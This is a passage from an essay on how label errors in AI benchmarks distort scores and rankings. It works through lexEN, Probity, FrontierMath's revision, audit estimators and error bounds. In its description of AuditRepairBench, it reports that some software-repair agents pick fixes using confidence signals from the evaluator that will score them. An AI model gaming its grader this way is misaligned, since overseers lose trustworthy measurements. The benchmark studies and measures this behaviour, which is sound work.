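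The record also doesn't show whether the review website influenced the votes, so it is unclear how much weight they deserve. The website hid the old label and the models' choices, but it highlighted every sense that either the earlier annotation or the flagging systems had found plausible. The written brief told reviewers that a highlight was not a hint and that the right sense might not be highlighted. Philippov and colleagues did not measure the effect of the highlights, but they say that a second review of some items without them would settle the question.

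The brief, which the team preserved with its own hash, also included an instruction to rate confidence in every item as high, medium or low. The website's export had no field for these ratings, so they are lost. Without them, nobody can tell a firm two-to-one vote from one in which all three lexicographers were close to guessing.

PH is also a co-author of the paper, while RF and PW had no other role in it. The individual choices are public, so a reader concerned about this can leave out PH's. RF and PW agreed on 208 of the 363 items (57.3%), and PH's vote was not needed to settle those.

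### The same answers under three keys

The team's evaluation tool, SenseBench, also keeps an audit trail for scores. For every run it stores the model version, the prompt, the date, the dataset's hash, and the raw request and response for each item. Whenever someone changes the code, an automatic check recomputes the published score from the raw responses. The records also include details that can't be seen from a score alone, for instance that a safety filter blocked Claude Fable 5 on 297 items and Claude Opus 4.8 answered those instead.

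With the answers on file, Philippov and colleagues could score the same predictions on the same 4,861 items under each of the three successive keys:

| System | 2017 key | 2022 key | lexEN key |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 85.4% | 91.8% | 95.6% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 85.6% | 91.9% | 95.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.2% | 92.1% | 94.9% |
| ConSeC | 81.8% | 84.2% | 84.9% |
| SANDWiCH | 86.6% | 86.1% | 85.2% |

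ConSeC and SANDWiCH are smaller systems built for this task. SANDWiCH has the highest score of the five under the 2017 key but scores more than ten points below GPT-5.5 under lexEN's key. Each system's answers are the same in both columns, so the difference between its two scores comes entirely from the labels.

The leader among the three large models also changes with the key. Claude Fable 5 leads under the first, Gemini 3.1 Pro under the second and GPT-5.5 under the third. The gaps are small, and even on lexEN the team's paired tests show no significant differences between the three models after correction for multiple comparisons.

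The last correction raised GPT-5.5's score by 3.8 points and ConSeC's by 0.7. The item-level record explains why:

| System | Items newly right | Items newly wrong | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 190 | 5 | +185 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 177 | 17 | +160 |
| ConSeC | 113 | 79 | +34 |

Part of this contrast comes from how the team selected items. A system loses a point when a label it matched changes. The lexicographers saw an item only if at least six GPT-5.5 variants had rejected its label, so GPT-5.5 had almost no matching labels to lose, but ConSeC could still lose points on labels it had matched. If a panel of systems like ConSeC had chosen the items, the lexicographers might have corrected different labels.

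Philippov and colleagues acknowledge that their method favours large language models. In its defence, they point out that Claude Fable 5 gained nearly as much as GPT-5.5, even though it came out after the flagging was complete and so cannot have influenced which items the experts saw. This rules out a benefit unique to GPT-5.5, but not one that large models share because they learned from similar text and tend to reject the same labels.

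### Scores on the reviewed and unreviewed items

lexEN's headline score averages over two very different slices. Philippov and colleagues report the score $s$ on all $N = 4{,}861$ items and the score $s_r$ on the $n_r = 307$ reviewed ones. The score on the unreviewed items follows from these. For GPT-5.5 it is

$$s_u = \frac{N s - n_r s_r}{N - n_r} = \frac{4861 \times 0.956 - 307 \times 0.661}{4554} \approx 0.976.$$

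| Model | All 4,861 items | 307 reviewed items | 4,554 unreviewed items (implied) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 95.6% | 66.1% | 97.6% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 95.2% | 68.1% | 97.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.9% | 64.8% | 96.9% |

GPT-5.5 misses about 214 items. Almost half of them (104) are among the 307 items that the experts reviewed, which make up 6% of the benchmark.

The selection of items affects both slices. The reviewed items were included because GPT-5.5 variants flagged their labels as wrong. GPT-5.5 now gets 203 of the 307 items right, but 190 of those answers were wrong under the 2022 key. Five other answers were right under that key and are now wrong. The same answers would have scored 18 out of 307, or 6%, under the old key. The rise to 66% shows that the lexicographers often agreed with the model. They also kept 96 of the old labels, so they did not automatically accept every flagged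 error.

The 97.6% is probably too high. The items whose labels GPT-5.5 disagreed with most consistently went to review, so the remaining labels were mostly ones it agreed with. If one of those labels is wrong, the item stays unreviewed. Claude Fable 5 then loses a point for a correct answer, and GPT-5.5 gains one if it repeats the wrong label.

GPT-5.5 leads Claude Fable 5 by about 19 items overall. It trails by six items on the reviewed subset and leads by 25 on the unreviewed one, so its overall lead comes entirely from labels the lexicographers never saw. Ten wrong labels of the kind just described would be enough to reverse that lead.

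### What lexEN cannot show about the other 94%

The lexicographers changed the labels of 58% of the flagged items. Philippov and colleagues warn that this is not an error rate for the 2022 benchmark, and they do not give one. The lexicographers saw only items that the panel had disputed. The team did not have them review a random sample of the other items, which would be needed to correct for verification bias.

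As a substitute, the team compared the 4,554 unreviewed labels with answers from five model families that were not on the flagging panel. All five gave the same answer, different from the label, on 16 items (0.35%), and at least four did on 51 (1.1%). The paper calls this a model-estimated bound that no human has verified.

"Bound" is too strong a word here, because models tend to share misreadings and the true number of errors could be above 51 or below 16. The models in this study do answer alike. On the 307 reviewed items, the average kappa was 0.788 between two of the three large models and 0.549 between a model and a lexicographer.

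The rate of labels needing a change could be estimated directly by sending 300 random unreviewed items to the three lexicographers, which would be slightly less work than the review they have already done. If they changed none of the labels, the upper 95% limit on that rate would be about 1%, or some 45 items. Philippov and colleagues say they intend to collect such a sample.

### How far three experts agree

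On the flagged items, Fleiss's kappa among the lexicographers was 0.537. All three gave the same response on 129 of the 363 items (35.5%). They chose the same sense for 124 of these and all declined to answer the other five.

The kappa depends on an unusual estimate of chance agreement. Each word has its own list of senses, so pooling all the labels spreads them over hundreds of categories and makes chance agreement look close to zero. But two people guessing at a word with two senses would agree half the time. Philippov and colleagues recomputed kappa using each item's own number of options, and it fell to 0.43.

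Neither value applies to the other 4,554 items, most of which are probably much easier. The low agreement on the flagged items means that many of the new labels are close calls. Of the 307 labels from the review, 183 rest on a two-to-one vote. Anyone who wants a stricter key can use the published choices to keep only the 124 unanimous items.

Many of the splits are over distinctions that can't be settled from the text. In one item, "says" follows a scientist's remark, and WordNet has separate senses of the verb for expressing something in words, uttering it aloud and declaring an opinion. PH noted that the remark could have been a written statement. When the team merged WordNet's senses into broader concepts, unanimous agreement rose from 35.5% to 63.1% and kappa rose to 0.740.

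This merging also raised GPT-5.5's score on the 307 reviewed items, from 66.1% to 87.0%. The team's company developed the broader concepts for its dictionary product, which the paper discloses as a competing interest. With three public sets of broader senses, the three large models averaged between 78% and 81%. A good part of the apparent error on these items therefore comes from how finely WordNet divides meanings, though the exact amount depends on who draws the broader groups.

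### A complete record behind a doubtful label

An audit trail lets readers check a label, but the label can still be wrong. One lexEN item concerns "negotiation" in "a 180-page negotiation text". The old label was the sense of a discussion intended to produce an agreement, and all three large models chose it too. The lexicographers unanimously changed it to the activity or business of negotiating. PH's reason was that such a text is the product of the negotiation, but this does not clearly favour either sense. The votes, the rule and the reason are all recorded, but a reader could still agree with the models.

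An audit trail can also document a correct answer that the model had no way of finding. Alam (2026), in *What the Window Does Not Contain*, found this fault in Probity, a benchmark of 470 questions about venture-financing documents. A person read each filing in full and recorded the answer with a supporting quote and a pointer to the source, but the model under test sees only an excerpt, which Alam calls the window.

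Alam checked whether each quote appeared in both the filing and the window, and 36 of the 470 items failed, though every Probity label has good evidence behind it by the usual standard. The quote was missing only from the window in 31 items, only from the filing's text in two, and from both in three.

The check against the filings had three possible results. Alam confirmed 416 quotes, found 5 absent, and could not check the remaining 49. If the only options had been pass and fail, those 49 would have needed one label or the other, and counting them as passes would have made the record look more complete than it was.

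The 36 failures did not all have the same cause:

- For 17 items, the window really did lack the evidence.
- For another 17, the answer was an ownership percentage. The window contained both numbers needed to work it out, and the "quote" was the annotator's own calculation, so no matching passage could exist.
- For two, Alam could not trace the label to any document on file, although the window was enough to answer the question.

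An automatic search for quotes would have treated all 36 alike, and discarding them would have removed many sound arithmetic questions. Recording whether each answer was quoted or calculated would have prevented the confusion.

Alam also looked for items on which the models agreed with one another against the label, and found seven. On each, at least eleven of the twelve model setups gave the same answer. Rereading showed that all seven questions allowed both answers. Each label had a supporting quote, but the quote could not rule out the other reading. Alam dropped the seven items without changing their labels, which left 427 items for the main analysis.

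The failed items also gave less stable results. Each model setup answered every question 20 times, and its answers varied on 25.5% of the failed items but only 8.7% of the clean ones. Alam predicted in advance that moving the window to include the evidence would make the answers steadier. On the ten items where this repair was possible, the share with varying answers fell by only 5.8 percentage points, with an interval from a rise of 4.9 to a fall of 16.5. The prediction failed, and the failed items were also harder and mostly numerical, so it remains unclear whether missing evidence causes the instability. A question whose evidence never reaches the model is still faulty, whether or not this makes the answers less stable.

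### A repeatable record with no check on its truth

Another way to build a trail is to make annotators cite the evidence for every label. Li, Li and Cheng (2026), in *Canonical Procedural Actions*, do this for logs of AI agents handling retail customer service. The labels describe what the agent is doing at each step. A message that says a product comes in blue and asks whether to change the order gets two labels, one for presenting options and one for requesting the customer's decision.

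Each label's record lists the agent's message or tool call where the action begins, any further agent steps that belong to it, and the surrounding events the annotator used as context. It also shows whether the annotator took the label from the existing codebook, proposed a new one, or abstained. The codebook has 24 entries and a version number, and the team kept a history of the decisions that produced it.

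The annotators were language models. Two separate runs, which the archive attributes to Claude Opus 5, labelled the same 32 logs with the same frozen instructions. They produced 499 and 491 labels. Li and colleagues measured the overlap as

$$A = \frac{2a}{2a + p + q},$$

where $a$ is the number of labels that match in both name and starting point, and $p$ and $q$ are the numbers that appear in only one of the runs. The result was 0.982, which corresponds to about 486 matches. When the two runs also had to cite the same context events, the overlap fell to 0.798. In other words, the runs often reached the same label from different evidence.

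Li and colleagues claim only that the procedure is repeatable. There was no human reference to compare with, and both runs could have made the same mistakes. Both runs also used incomplete logs, because the software cut every tool's inputs and results to 110 characters. If the decisive detail came after the cut, it was missing from both runs' input, and both might have given the same wrong label with a valid pointer to the event.

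Two further tests show that the 0.982 is weak evidence of the labels' quality. When Li and colleagues replaced all 24 labels with a single one, the overlap rose to 0.986, so a codebook that distinguished nothing would have scored slightly higher. Simple rules based on which tool the agent had called reproduced the labels for tool calls with an overlap of 0.997. Labels for the agent's messages, which require interpretation, had an overlap of 0.971. The lowest overlap for any single label was 0.816.

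A trail like this is still useful for a benchmark. Someone with the full logs could follow the pointers, read the text that the 110-character cut removed, and find the labels that need to change. Without the pointers, they would have to annotate the logs again.

### When only part of the record is public

Some teams keep a full audit trail but can't publish all of it because of size, licences, privacy or the risk of leaking answers. *AuditRepairBench* (Hu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a dataset with several levels of access.

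AuditRepairBench concerns agents that repair software. Such an agent typically writes several candidate fixes and submits one. Some agents choose a fix using signals from the evaluator that will later score them, such as its confidence in a verdict, so their leaderboard rank may depend on which evaluator the organisers use. Each record pairs a normal run with runs in which the researchers blocked these signals. The label has three possible values: blocking the signals changed the chosen fix, it did not, or the case is too uncertain to call.

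| Part of the record | Who can get it |
|---|---|
| Subset of 12,000 records (42 GB) | Anyone |
| All 96,000 executed records | People with approved access |
| Outputs of the commercial models used as judges | Nobody; users have to generate them again with their own accounts |

The open subset contains an eighth of the executed records. A simplified analysis of it ranks the agents much as the full analysis does, with a Kendall correlation of 0.88. If there are no ties, about 94% of pairs of agents are in the same order in both rankings. Outsiders can therefore use the subset to check the general ranking, but they have to apply for access to check a label in the other seven-eighths.

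The files store raw facts (such as the task, the candidate fixes and the chosen winner) separately from the scores that the team's analysis added. A user who distrusts the analysis can discard its scores and compute new labels from the raw facts. Hu and colleagues also collected 1,340 human labels on 940 records. They use the labels to check the automatic analysis and do not merge them into a single reference answer.

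The public file does not contain the full runs, but the records include hashes of the two runs that each comparison uses. Anyone who later gets access to the full runs can use the hashes to confirm that the published label was based on them.

The judges' outputs are the weakest part of the trail. Companies update and withdraw commercial models, and a judge may give a different verdict on a second run. Rerunning a judge can show whether it gives a similar result today, but if the result differs, a reader can't tell whether the original label was wrong or the judge has changed. For labels that depend on these outputs, readers need the originals to reconstruct the decision.

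## What uneven checking does to a reported score

A benchmark's total score is a weighted average of its slice scores. If slice $h$ holds $N_h$ of the $N$ items, and the model matches the reference label on a share $s_h$ of them, the total is

$$S = \sum_h w_h s_h, \qquad w_h = \frac{N_h}{N}.$$

The model's true accuracy $A$ is the same average taken over $a_h$, the share of each slice that the model really answers correctly. A paper reports $S$, but readers usually want $A$. Each slice contributes to the difference in proportion to its size, so a careful review of 200 items does little to bring $S$ closer to $A$ when most of the score comes from 500 unchecked items.

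### From label errors to a measured score

Take a single slice with true accuracy $a$ and label error rate $e$. A model earns a point either by answering correctly where the label is correct, or by giving a wrong answer that happens to be the wrong label. Let $q$ now stand for the chance that a wrong answer matches a wrong label. If the model's errors are independent of the label errors, the measured score is

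$$s = a(1-e) + (1-a)\,e\,q.$$

The value of $q$ depends on the format. It is 1 for yes/no questions, about 1/3 for four-option questions if models pick wrong options at random, and close to 0 when the answer is a long number.

A perfect model has $a = 1$ and scores $1-e$, which is the ceiling under independence. If 5% of the labels are wrong, the ceiling is 95%. A score well above the ceiling suggests that the estimate of $e$ is too high or that the model repeats wrong labels, perhaps because it memorised a public answer key.

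Solving for $a$ gives a corrected score:

$$a = \frac{s - eq}{1 - e - eq}.$$

With a measured score of 90%, an error rate of 5% and $q = 1/3$, the true accuracy is 94.6%. But this correction assumes that model errors and label errors are independent, which is often false. Models and annotators both make more mistakes on hard questions, and a model that helped write the labels will tend to share their errors.

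### A range that does not need independence

Without that assumption, the label error rate still limits the error in the score, because an answer can be marked incorrectly only where the label is wrong. Let $u$ be the share of items on which the model answers correctly but loses the point, and $v$ the share on which it repeats the wrong label and gains a point.

The measured score is then exactly $s = a - u + v$. Since $u$ and $v$ together can't exceed $e$,

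$$|s - a| \le e, \qquad\text{and for the whole benchmark}\qquad |S - A| \le \sum_h w_h e_h.$$

Questions with no single right answer belong in $e$ as well, because any mark on them is arbitrary.

Suppose the pharmacy team can put an upper limit on the error rate in each of its three slices:

| Slice | Items | Upper limit on the label error rate | Most keys that could be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audited | 200 | 1% | 2 |
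| Reviewed once | 300 | 5% | 15 |
| Inherited | 500 | 12% | 60 |
| All | 1,000 | 7.7% | 77 |

A model that scores 90% has a true accuracy between 82.3% and 97.7%. The inherited questions account for 60 of the 77 items that make up the margin in each direction, so further checking should start with them.

If the team had never audited the inherited questions, all 500 of their keys could be wrong. The upper limit for the whole benchmark would then be 517 wrong keys, and the true accuracy could be anywhere from 38.3% to 100%. It is implausible that half the keys in an exam collection are wrong, but a reader who thinks 12% is more realistic is guessing about the collection without evidence from the team.

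Publishing the slice scores narrows the range without further auditing, because no slice can have a true accuracy above 100% or below zero. If the model scored 90% on each slice, the range including the unaudited inherited questions shrinks to between 43.3% and 96.7%. On the other 500 questions alone, the range is 86.6% to 93.4%, which covers fewer questions but is narrow enough to be useful.

These ranges are separate from the error bar that papers often print beside a score. A score of 90% on 1,000 items has a sampling margin of about 1.9 points either way, from chance in the choice of questions. That margin leaves out label errors, which here could add as much as 7.7 points. If each of the three limits is a 95% upper limit from an audit, the team can be only about 85% confident that all three hold.

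### Where in the range the truth is likely to be

The top of the range is more plausible than the bottom, because a model that is usually right loses a point on almost every item whose key is wrong. If label errors are independent of the model's errors, $q$ is 1/3 and the error rates are at their limits, a measured 90% corresponds to a true accuracy of 97.4%, close to the top.

To reach the bottom of the range, the model would have to give the same wrong answer as the key on all 77 items. That would be very unlikely if pharmacists wrote the keys without help from a model. It is more plausible if a closely related model drafted the keys, or if the team corrected a key only when this model's answer differed from it. How the labels were written and corrected therefore also affects the likely direction of the error. Human mistakes tend to make a strong model's score too low, while labels from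 a similar model can make it too high.

### Comparing two models

When two models give the same answer to a question, they get the same score on it, whether or not the key is correct. A wrong key can therefore distort a comparison only on questions that the models answer differently. The table shows how a wrong key on such a question affects model A's lead over model B.

| Model A's answer | Model B's answer | Measured lead | True lead | Shift |
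|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | The wrong key | −1 | +1 | −2 |
| Right | Another wrong answer | 0 | +1 | −1 |
| The wrong key | Another wrong answer | +1 | 0 | +1 |
| The wrong key | Right | +1 | −1 | +2 |

Let $d$ be the share of items that have a wrong key and on which the two models answer differently. The measured lead then differs from the true lead by at most $2d$. On a benchmark of 1,000 items, ten such items can erase a two-point lead. The top two models on lexEN are about 19 items apart.

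The same reasoning suggests a small audit. Suppose two models score 92% and 90% and give different answers to 60 of the 1,000 questions. If experts establish the right answers to those 60, they know the true lead exactly, however bad the other 940 keys are. They can't estimate either model's overall accuracy from the 60, because they chose only questions on which the models disagree. The audit also requires answers that an evaluator can recognise as the same, such as letters or numbers, whereas two programs or two essays will almost always differ.

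### Correcting the score with a random audit

A team that wants the accuracy itself can estimate it from a random audit. Let $m_i$ be the model's mark on item $i$ under the published label, 1 or 0, and let $t_i$ be its mark once an auditor has settled the right answer. If item $i$ had a known chance $\pi_i$ of entering the audit, the corrected estimate is

$$\hat A = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} m_i \;+\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{audit}} \frac{t_i - m_i}{\pi_i}.$$

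The first term is the ordinary score on all items. The second adds up the corrections from the audit, scaling each one to also represent items the auditors didn't check, so an item with a one-in-five chance of selection counts five times. On average over possible samples, the second term equals the true accuracy minus the measured score, so the estimate is unbiased even if the model and the labels make the same mistakes.

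Suppose the pharmacy team knows nothing about its error rates and audits 150 questions, with more from the inherited slice:

| Slice | Audited | Chance of selection | Marks changed from wrong to right | Marks changed from right to wrong | Scaled correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audited earlier | 20 of 200 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reviewed once | 30 of 300 | 0.1 | 1 | 0 | +10 |
| Inherited | 100 of 500 | 0.2 | 7 | 1 | +30 |

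The model had 900 points, so the corrected estimate is 940, or 94%. The standard error is about 1.6 percentage points, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 91% to 97%. This interval is narrower than the range from the error limits because the auditors examined the marks directly and did not have to allow for the worst case.

Prediction-powered inference, a statistical method for combining many machine predictions with a few trusted labels, uses the same construction. It takes a prediction for every item and subtracts the bias estimated from the trusted sample. In a benchmark, the mark each answer gets under the published label takes the place of the prediction.

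Using the original marks doesn't always improve the estimate. In the inherited slice, the audit changed 8% of the marks. If the measured score there was 90%, the corrected score is 96%, which means the model truly missed only 4% of the questions. When the audit changes more marks than the model truly missed, scoring the model on just the 100 audited questions gives a steadier estimate for the slice than correcting the old score. Some versions of prediction-powered inference avoid this problem by giving the original marks less weight when they track the correct marks poorly.

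The method fails if some items could never enter the audit. Their $\pi_i$ is zero, so no sampled item can represent them and they add nothing to the second term, which amounts to assuming their labels are correct. This applied to about a third of the questions in the audit of medical answer keys. For such items, only the worst-case range can be reported. If the pharmacy team had left the inherited questions out of its audit, and the model had scored 90% on every slice, the most that could be reported is a range of 46% to 96%, plus the sampling error from the other slices.

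### The same output under two sets of labels

The most direct way to test how labels affect a score is to keep the output fixed and change the labels. Kulshreshtha, Dalmia and Mukherji (2026), in *Same Output, Different Gold*, did this with a commercial benchmark for finding personal information, such as names and tax numbers, in customer-service texts in six languages. Two annotators had independently marked the relevant passages in nearly all of its 24,939 texts, and a production pipeline had combined their work into the delivered labels. Experts also marked about a tenth of the texts from scratch.

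The experts' labels differed from the delivered ones on 22.0% of the 2,628 texts with all of these versions. Most disagreements in this benchmark are about where a passage begins and ends, such as whether a title is part of a name. Both sets of labels are therefore defensible, and the comparison doesn't show which is correct.

The scored outputs were the annotators' own markings, not those of AI models:

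| Output | F1 under the delivered labels | F1 under the experts' labels | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator A | 91.62 | 86.67 | −4.95 |
| Annotator B | 88.79 | 86.79 | −2.00 |
| A's lead | +2.83 | −0.12 | −2.95 |

The 95% interval for the change in A's lead runs from 1.97 to 3.87 points, so the change is unlikely to be due to chance. In Hindi, A went from 3.97 points ahead to 1.30 points behind, but the interval for the second figure includes a tie.

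The cause was a pipeline default that kept annotator A's version 98.7% of the time when the annotators disagreed and nobody adjudicated. As a result, A's output was partly scored against a copy of itself, which can push a score towards the wrong end of its range. No description of the benchmark mentioned this default. Kulshreshtha and colleagues tried to remove the effect by keeping only texts on which the delivered labels matched neither annotator. A's lead fell to about zero on those texts, but only 135 remained and the interval spans nine points.

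The checking was also uneven across languages. A third annotator looked at 61.3% of the Hindi texts but only 25.1% of the Polish ones. Disagreements were silently settled in A's favour by default on 16.5% of the Arabic texts, compared with 4.2% of the Chinese ones.

Kulshreshtha and colleagues suggest publishing a "reference-sensitivity band", the amount a score moves when one defensible set of labels replaces another. They calculate a band of 6.3 points for this benchmark, or 3.4 using annotator B, whose work the default did not favour. The band is specific to this pipeline and would probably differ for AI models, which don't share a vendor and guidelines with the people who made the labels. But any team that has kept its individual annotations can calculate its own band without new labelling.

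### When changed labels leave the results in place

Replacing many labels sometimes hardly matters. *RGDT-Bench* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models that apply written rules to a case fully justify their decisions. In one example, a model correctly rejects a claim because of a missed deadline but overlooks that the deadline had been waived. A language model extracts the statements made in each response, and a program compares them with a reference list to decide whether the justification is complete.

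Three senior legal professionals independently judged 720 responses, 180 from each of four tasks. Their majority verdict matched the automatic label on 627 responses (87.08%). By task, this match rate ranged from 79.44% for basketball transactions to 97.78% for contracts.

The overall agreement figure is somewhat inflated by the 144 responses in which the final decision was wrong. A wrong decision makes the justification incomplete by definition, and the automatic and human labels agreed on all 144. The benchmark's main result concerns the other 576 responses, in which the decision was correct. All 93 disagreements were among these, so agreement on them was 83.9%.

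Zhao and colleagues then recalculated that main result, the share of correct decisions with an incomplete justification, using the human labels:

| Task | Automatic labels | Human labels | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | 42.96% | 41.87% | −1.09 |
| Transaction | 35.63% | 37.39% | +1.76 |
| Regulation | 33.33% | 33.07% | −0.26 |
| Contract | 30.62% | 28.93% | −1.68 |

The order of the tasks stayed the same, and no figure moved by as much as two points. In the transaction task, the lawyers changed 37 of the 180 labels, but the result moved by only 1.76 points because changes from complete to incomplete nearly cancelled out changes the opposite way. The worst-case range, by contrast, allows for errors that all go in one direction.

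A comparison between two scoring models also held under the human labels. Zhao and colleagues trained one model to recognise complete justifications, using the automatic labels, and the other only to recognise correct answers. They measured how often each model scored a complete justification above an incomplete one, where guessing gives 50%. Among correct answers, the first model reached 66.84% under the human labels and the second 53.08%. If the first model had learned only the quirks of the automatic labels, its lead should have largely disappeared.

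The reanalysis is weaker evidence about the six language models that wrote the responses. The lawyers changed 24 of the 120 labels for gpt-oss-20B but one of 120 for the smaller DeepSeek model. Such uneven label errors could affect a comparison between the two models, but the recalculated results are broken down by task, not by model.

### FrontierMath before and after its revision

A much larger correction came in June 2026, when the research organisation Epoch AI announced a second version of its mathematics benchmark, FrontierMath. According to the organisation's newsletter, *The Epoch Brief* (2026), an audit had addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Scores rose for all models, while the rankings stayed similar. The changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones, out of an original 350.

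GPT-5.4 Pro has results on both versions. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports its original scores as 50% on Tiers 1–3 and 38% on the harder Tier 4. A newsletter by Doroshenko gives its scores on the revised problems. The last column of the table multiplies the revised score by the share of problems that needed no change. This is the independence formula with $q = 0$, which is reasonable because the benchmark's answers are mostly large integers or complicated expressions.

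| Problems | Corrected or removed | Original score | Revised score | Original score that the formula predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 128 of 300 (42.7%) | 50% | 82.5% | 47% |
| Tier 4 | 19 of 50 (38%) | 38% | 58.5% | 36% |

The predictions are close, although the two runs may have used different settings. The pattern fits errors that made every model lose the point in roughly the same way. It also explains why the rankings barely changed, because multiplying all scores by about 0.57 doesn't change their order. However, "similar" is not a rank correlation, and models next to each other on the leaderboard may have swapped places.

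The absolute scores had been badly misleading, and there was little sign of this in earlier estimates of the error rate. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025) cites the original release's estimate that 7% of problems were faulty. By October 2025, Epoch knew of uncorrected errors in 2% of problems and, to be cautious, assumed errors in 10%. Across all runs, models had solved 165 (57%) of the 290 private problems in Tiers 1–3 at least once. Epoch guessed that many more runs might raise this to 70%, and concluded that about 20% of the problems were sound but probably too hard for the models of the time.

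With 42.7% of the problems faulty, the highest score for a perfect model would have been about 57%, the share that models had already solved. The unsolved problems may not be the same as the faulty ones, since a model can sometimes guess what a flawed question was meant to ask. But if the two groups mostly overlapped, few sound problems remained unsolved. Because the error rate had been underestimated, faulty problems had looked difficult.

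Rerunning only some models after a correction can bias the comparison between them. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records that in January 2026 Epoch fixed the wording of one Tier 4 problem and reran it only for models that had scored above 10% on that tier. Two versions of GPT-5.2 solved it. Weaker models were not rerun, so the correction could only widen the gap. One problem is worth 2.1 percentage points on a 48-problem test. The effect was probably small here because a weak model was unlikely to solve the problem, but the same practice on dozens of problems would distort a leaderboard.

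### Are rankings sturdier than scores?

The computer scientist Moritz Hardt calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning" in Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026). His research group has built a case that their rankings can nevertheless be reliable when their labels are not. Under independent errors with the same $e$ and $q$ for both models, the formula for the measured score gives

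$$s_A - s_B = (a_A - a_B)(1 - e - eq).$$

As in Dorner and Hardt's theorem, wrong labels shrink the better model's lead but don't reverse it as long as $e + eq$ is below 1.

The group's best-known evidence comes from image recognition. *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, describes ImageNot, a counterpart to ImageNet built from a noisy web crawl, with images selected only by the similarity of their captions. Popular network designs ranked in exactly the same order on both datasets, and each improved on its predecessors by about the same relative amount. FrontierMath's similar rankings before and after the revision are consistent with this result.

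The argument is convincing when the models are far apart and the labels are unconnected to any of them. ImageNot compares designs from a period of rapid progress, with large gaps between them. Leading language models are often within a point or two of each other, close enough for a few wrong keys to matter. On lexEN, the leader among the three large models changed with each revision of the key. Kulshreshtha and colleagues also cite a 2021 study by Northcutt and colleagues, which found that correcting label errors in test sets can reorder models.

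Rankings are also unreliable if the labels came from, or passed through, one of the systems being ranked or a closely related system. Annotator A's lead is an example. The formula above doesn't apply there because one system is much more likely than the other to match a wrong label.

Uneven error rates can reverse a ranking even when the labels favour nobody. Suppose a benchmark has two slices of 500 questions. One has no wrong keys, the other has 12%, and no model ever matches a wrong key:

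| | Right answers, clean slice | Right answers, faulty slice | True total | Measured total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 470 | 400 | 870 | 822 |
| Model B | 435 | 438 | 873 | about 820 |

Model B is better overall but earns more of its points in the faulty slice, where each correct answer has a 12% chance of being marked wrong. The reported scores reverse the ranking only because the two models are nearly tied. A larger reversal would require a bigger difference in error rates or in the models' strengths.

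Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, treat the tasks in a benchmark as voters and the models as candidates. They test how stable the rankings are by adding different amounts of label noise to different tasks (explained in slides by Zhang, 2025) and, separately, by adding weak models that should make no difference. They found that the more the model rankings differed from task to task, the less stable the overall ranking was. A benchmark assembled from several sources is likely to have both varied tasks and unequal label quality, so its overall ranking deserves less trust than a ranking within one subset.

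Some decisions depend on a model's accuracy rather than its rank. A hospital that requires 95% accuracy from a drug-dosing assistant gains little from knowing that a model is the best available. FrontierMath's rankings were roughly right in 2025, but anyone who used its scores to judge how close AI was to solving such problems would have been far off.

### Slices differ in difficulty too

A model may score 92% on the expert-reviewed part of a benchmark and 78% on the inherited part. It is tempting to blame the inherited labels, but the inherited questions may simply be harder. The gap between two slice scores is the gap in true accuracy plus whatever the labels contribute:

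$$s_1 - s_2 = (a_1 - a_2) + (b_1 - b_2), \qquad |b_h| \le e_h,$$

where $b_h$ is the measured score minus the true accuracy in slice $h$. With error limits of 1% and 12%, the labels can explain at most 13 of the 14 points. They may also explain none of them.

The better-checked subset can also have the lower score, because teams often send their most disputed items to experts. Experts reviewed the most disputed items in lexEN, and the three large models scored far lower on those items than on the rest.

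In the six-language benchmark, switching from the delivered labels to the experts' labels narrowed one gap between languages and reversed another. Annotator A scored 7.9 points lower in Arabic than in Chinese under the delivered labels and 6.4 points lower under the experts', so most of that gap had little to do with which labels were used. A scored 0.8 points higher in Hindi than in Swedish under the delivered labels but 6.0 points lower under the experts', although the Swedish scores are especially imprecise. A reader with only the delivered scores could not have told which gap would reverse.

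A third possible cause is prior access to the problems, as with FrontierMath. OpenAI funded the benchmark and has access to many of the problems and solutions, while Epoch AI holds out the rest. On the original version, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the accessible problems and 42% of the held-out ones in Tiers 1–3, but 25% of the accessible problems and 55% of the held-out ones in Tier 4. Epoch found neither difference statistically significant. Prior exposure, difficulty, faulty problems and chance could each produce such gaps. To measure how much of a gap comes from the labels, a team has to mark the same answers against both the old and the corrected labels, separately in each slice.

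## What benchmark papers disclose at present

To estimate how far label errors could move a score, a reader needs to know who labelled each slice, who checked the labels and how many errors they found. Several teams have counted how often papers report this kind of information. One of the larger counts in natural language processing (NLP), *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026), examined papers from the main venues of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) and found 2,667 annotation tasks in 1,603 papers published between 2018 and 2025.

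### Why the study counts tasks

In this study, an annotation task is a single setup in which people follow the same instructions on the same data. If a paper has crowdworkers label posts and then asks three linguists to rate a model's summaries, it contains two tasks. Counting whole papers would credit this paper for describing its linguists, even if it gave no information about the crowdworkers. The average paper has 1.66 tasks.

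The same reasoning applies to slices, but a task in the study is not the same as a slice. The study's extraction rules merge several datasets into one task if the same annotators applied the same labels to them, so slices from different sources can end up in a single record. Inherited labels produce no task because they involve no new annotation. The pharmacy team's 500 copied questions would therefore not be counted, and leaving them out of the paper would not lower its result.

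### The reporting score

Each task gets a score for how much the paper reports about it:

$$\text{score}(t) = \frac{|R_t|}{|A_t|}.$$

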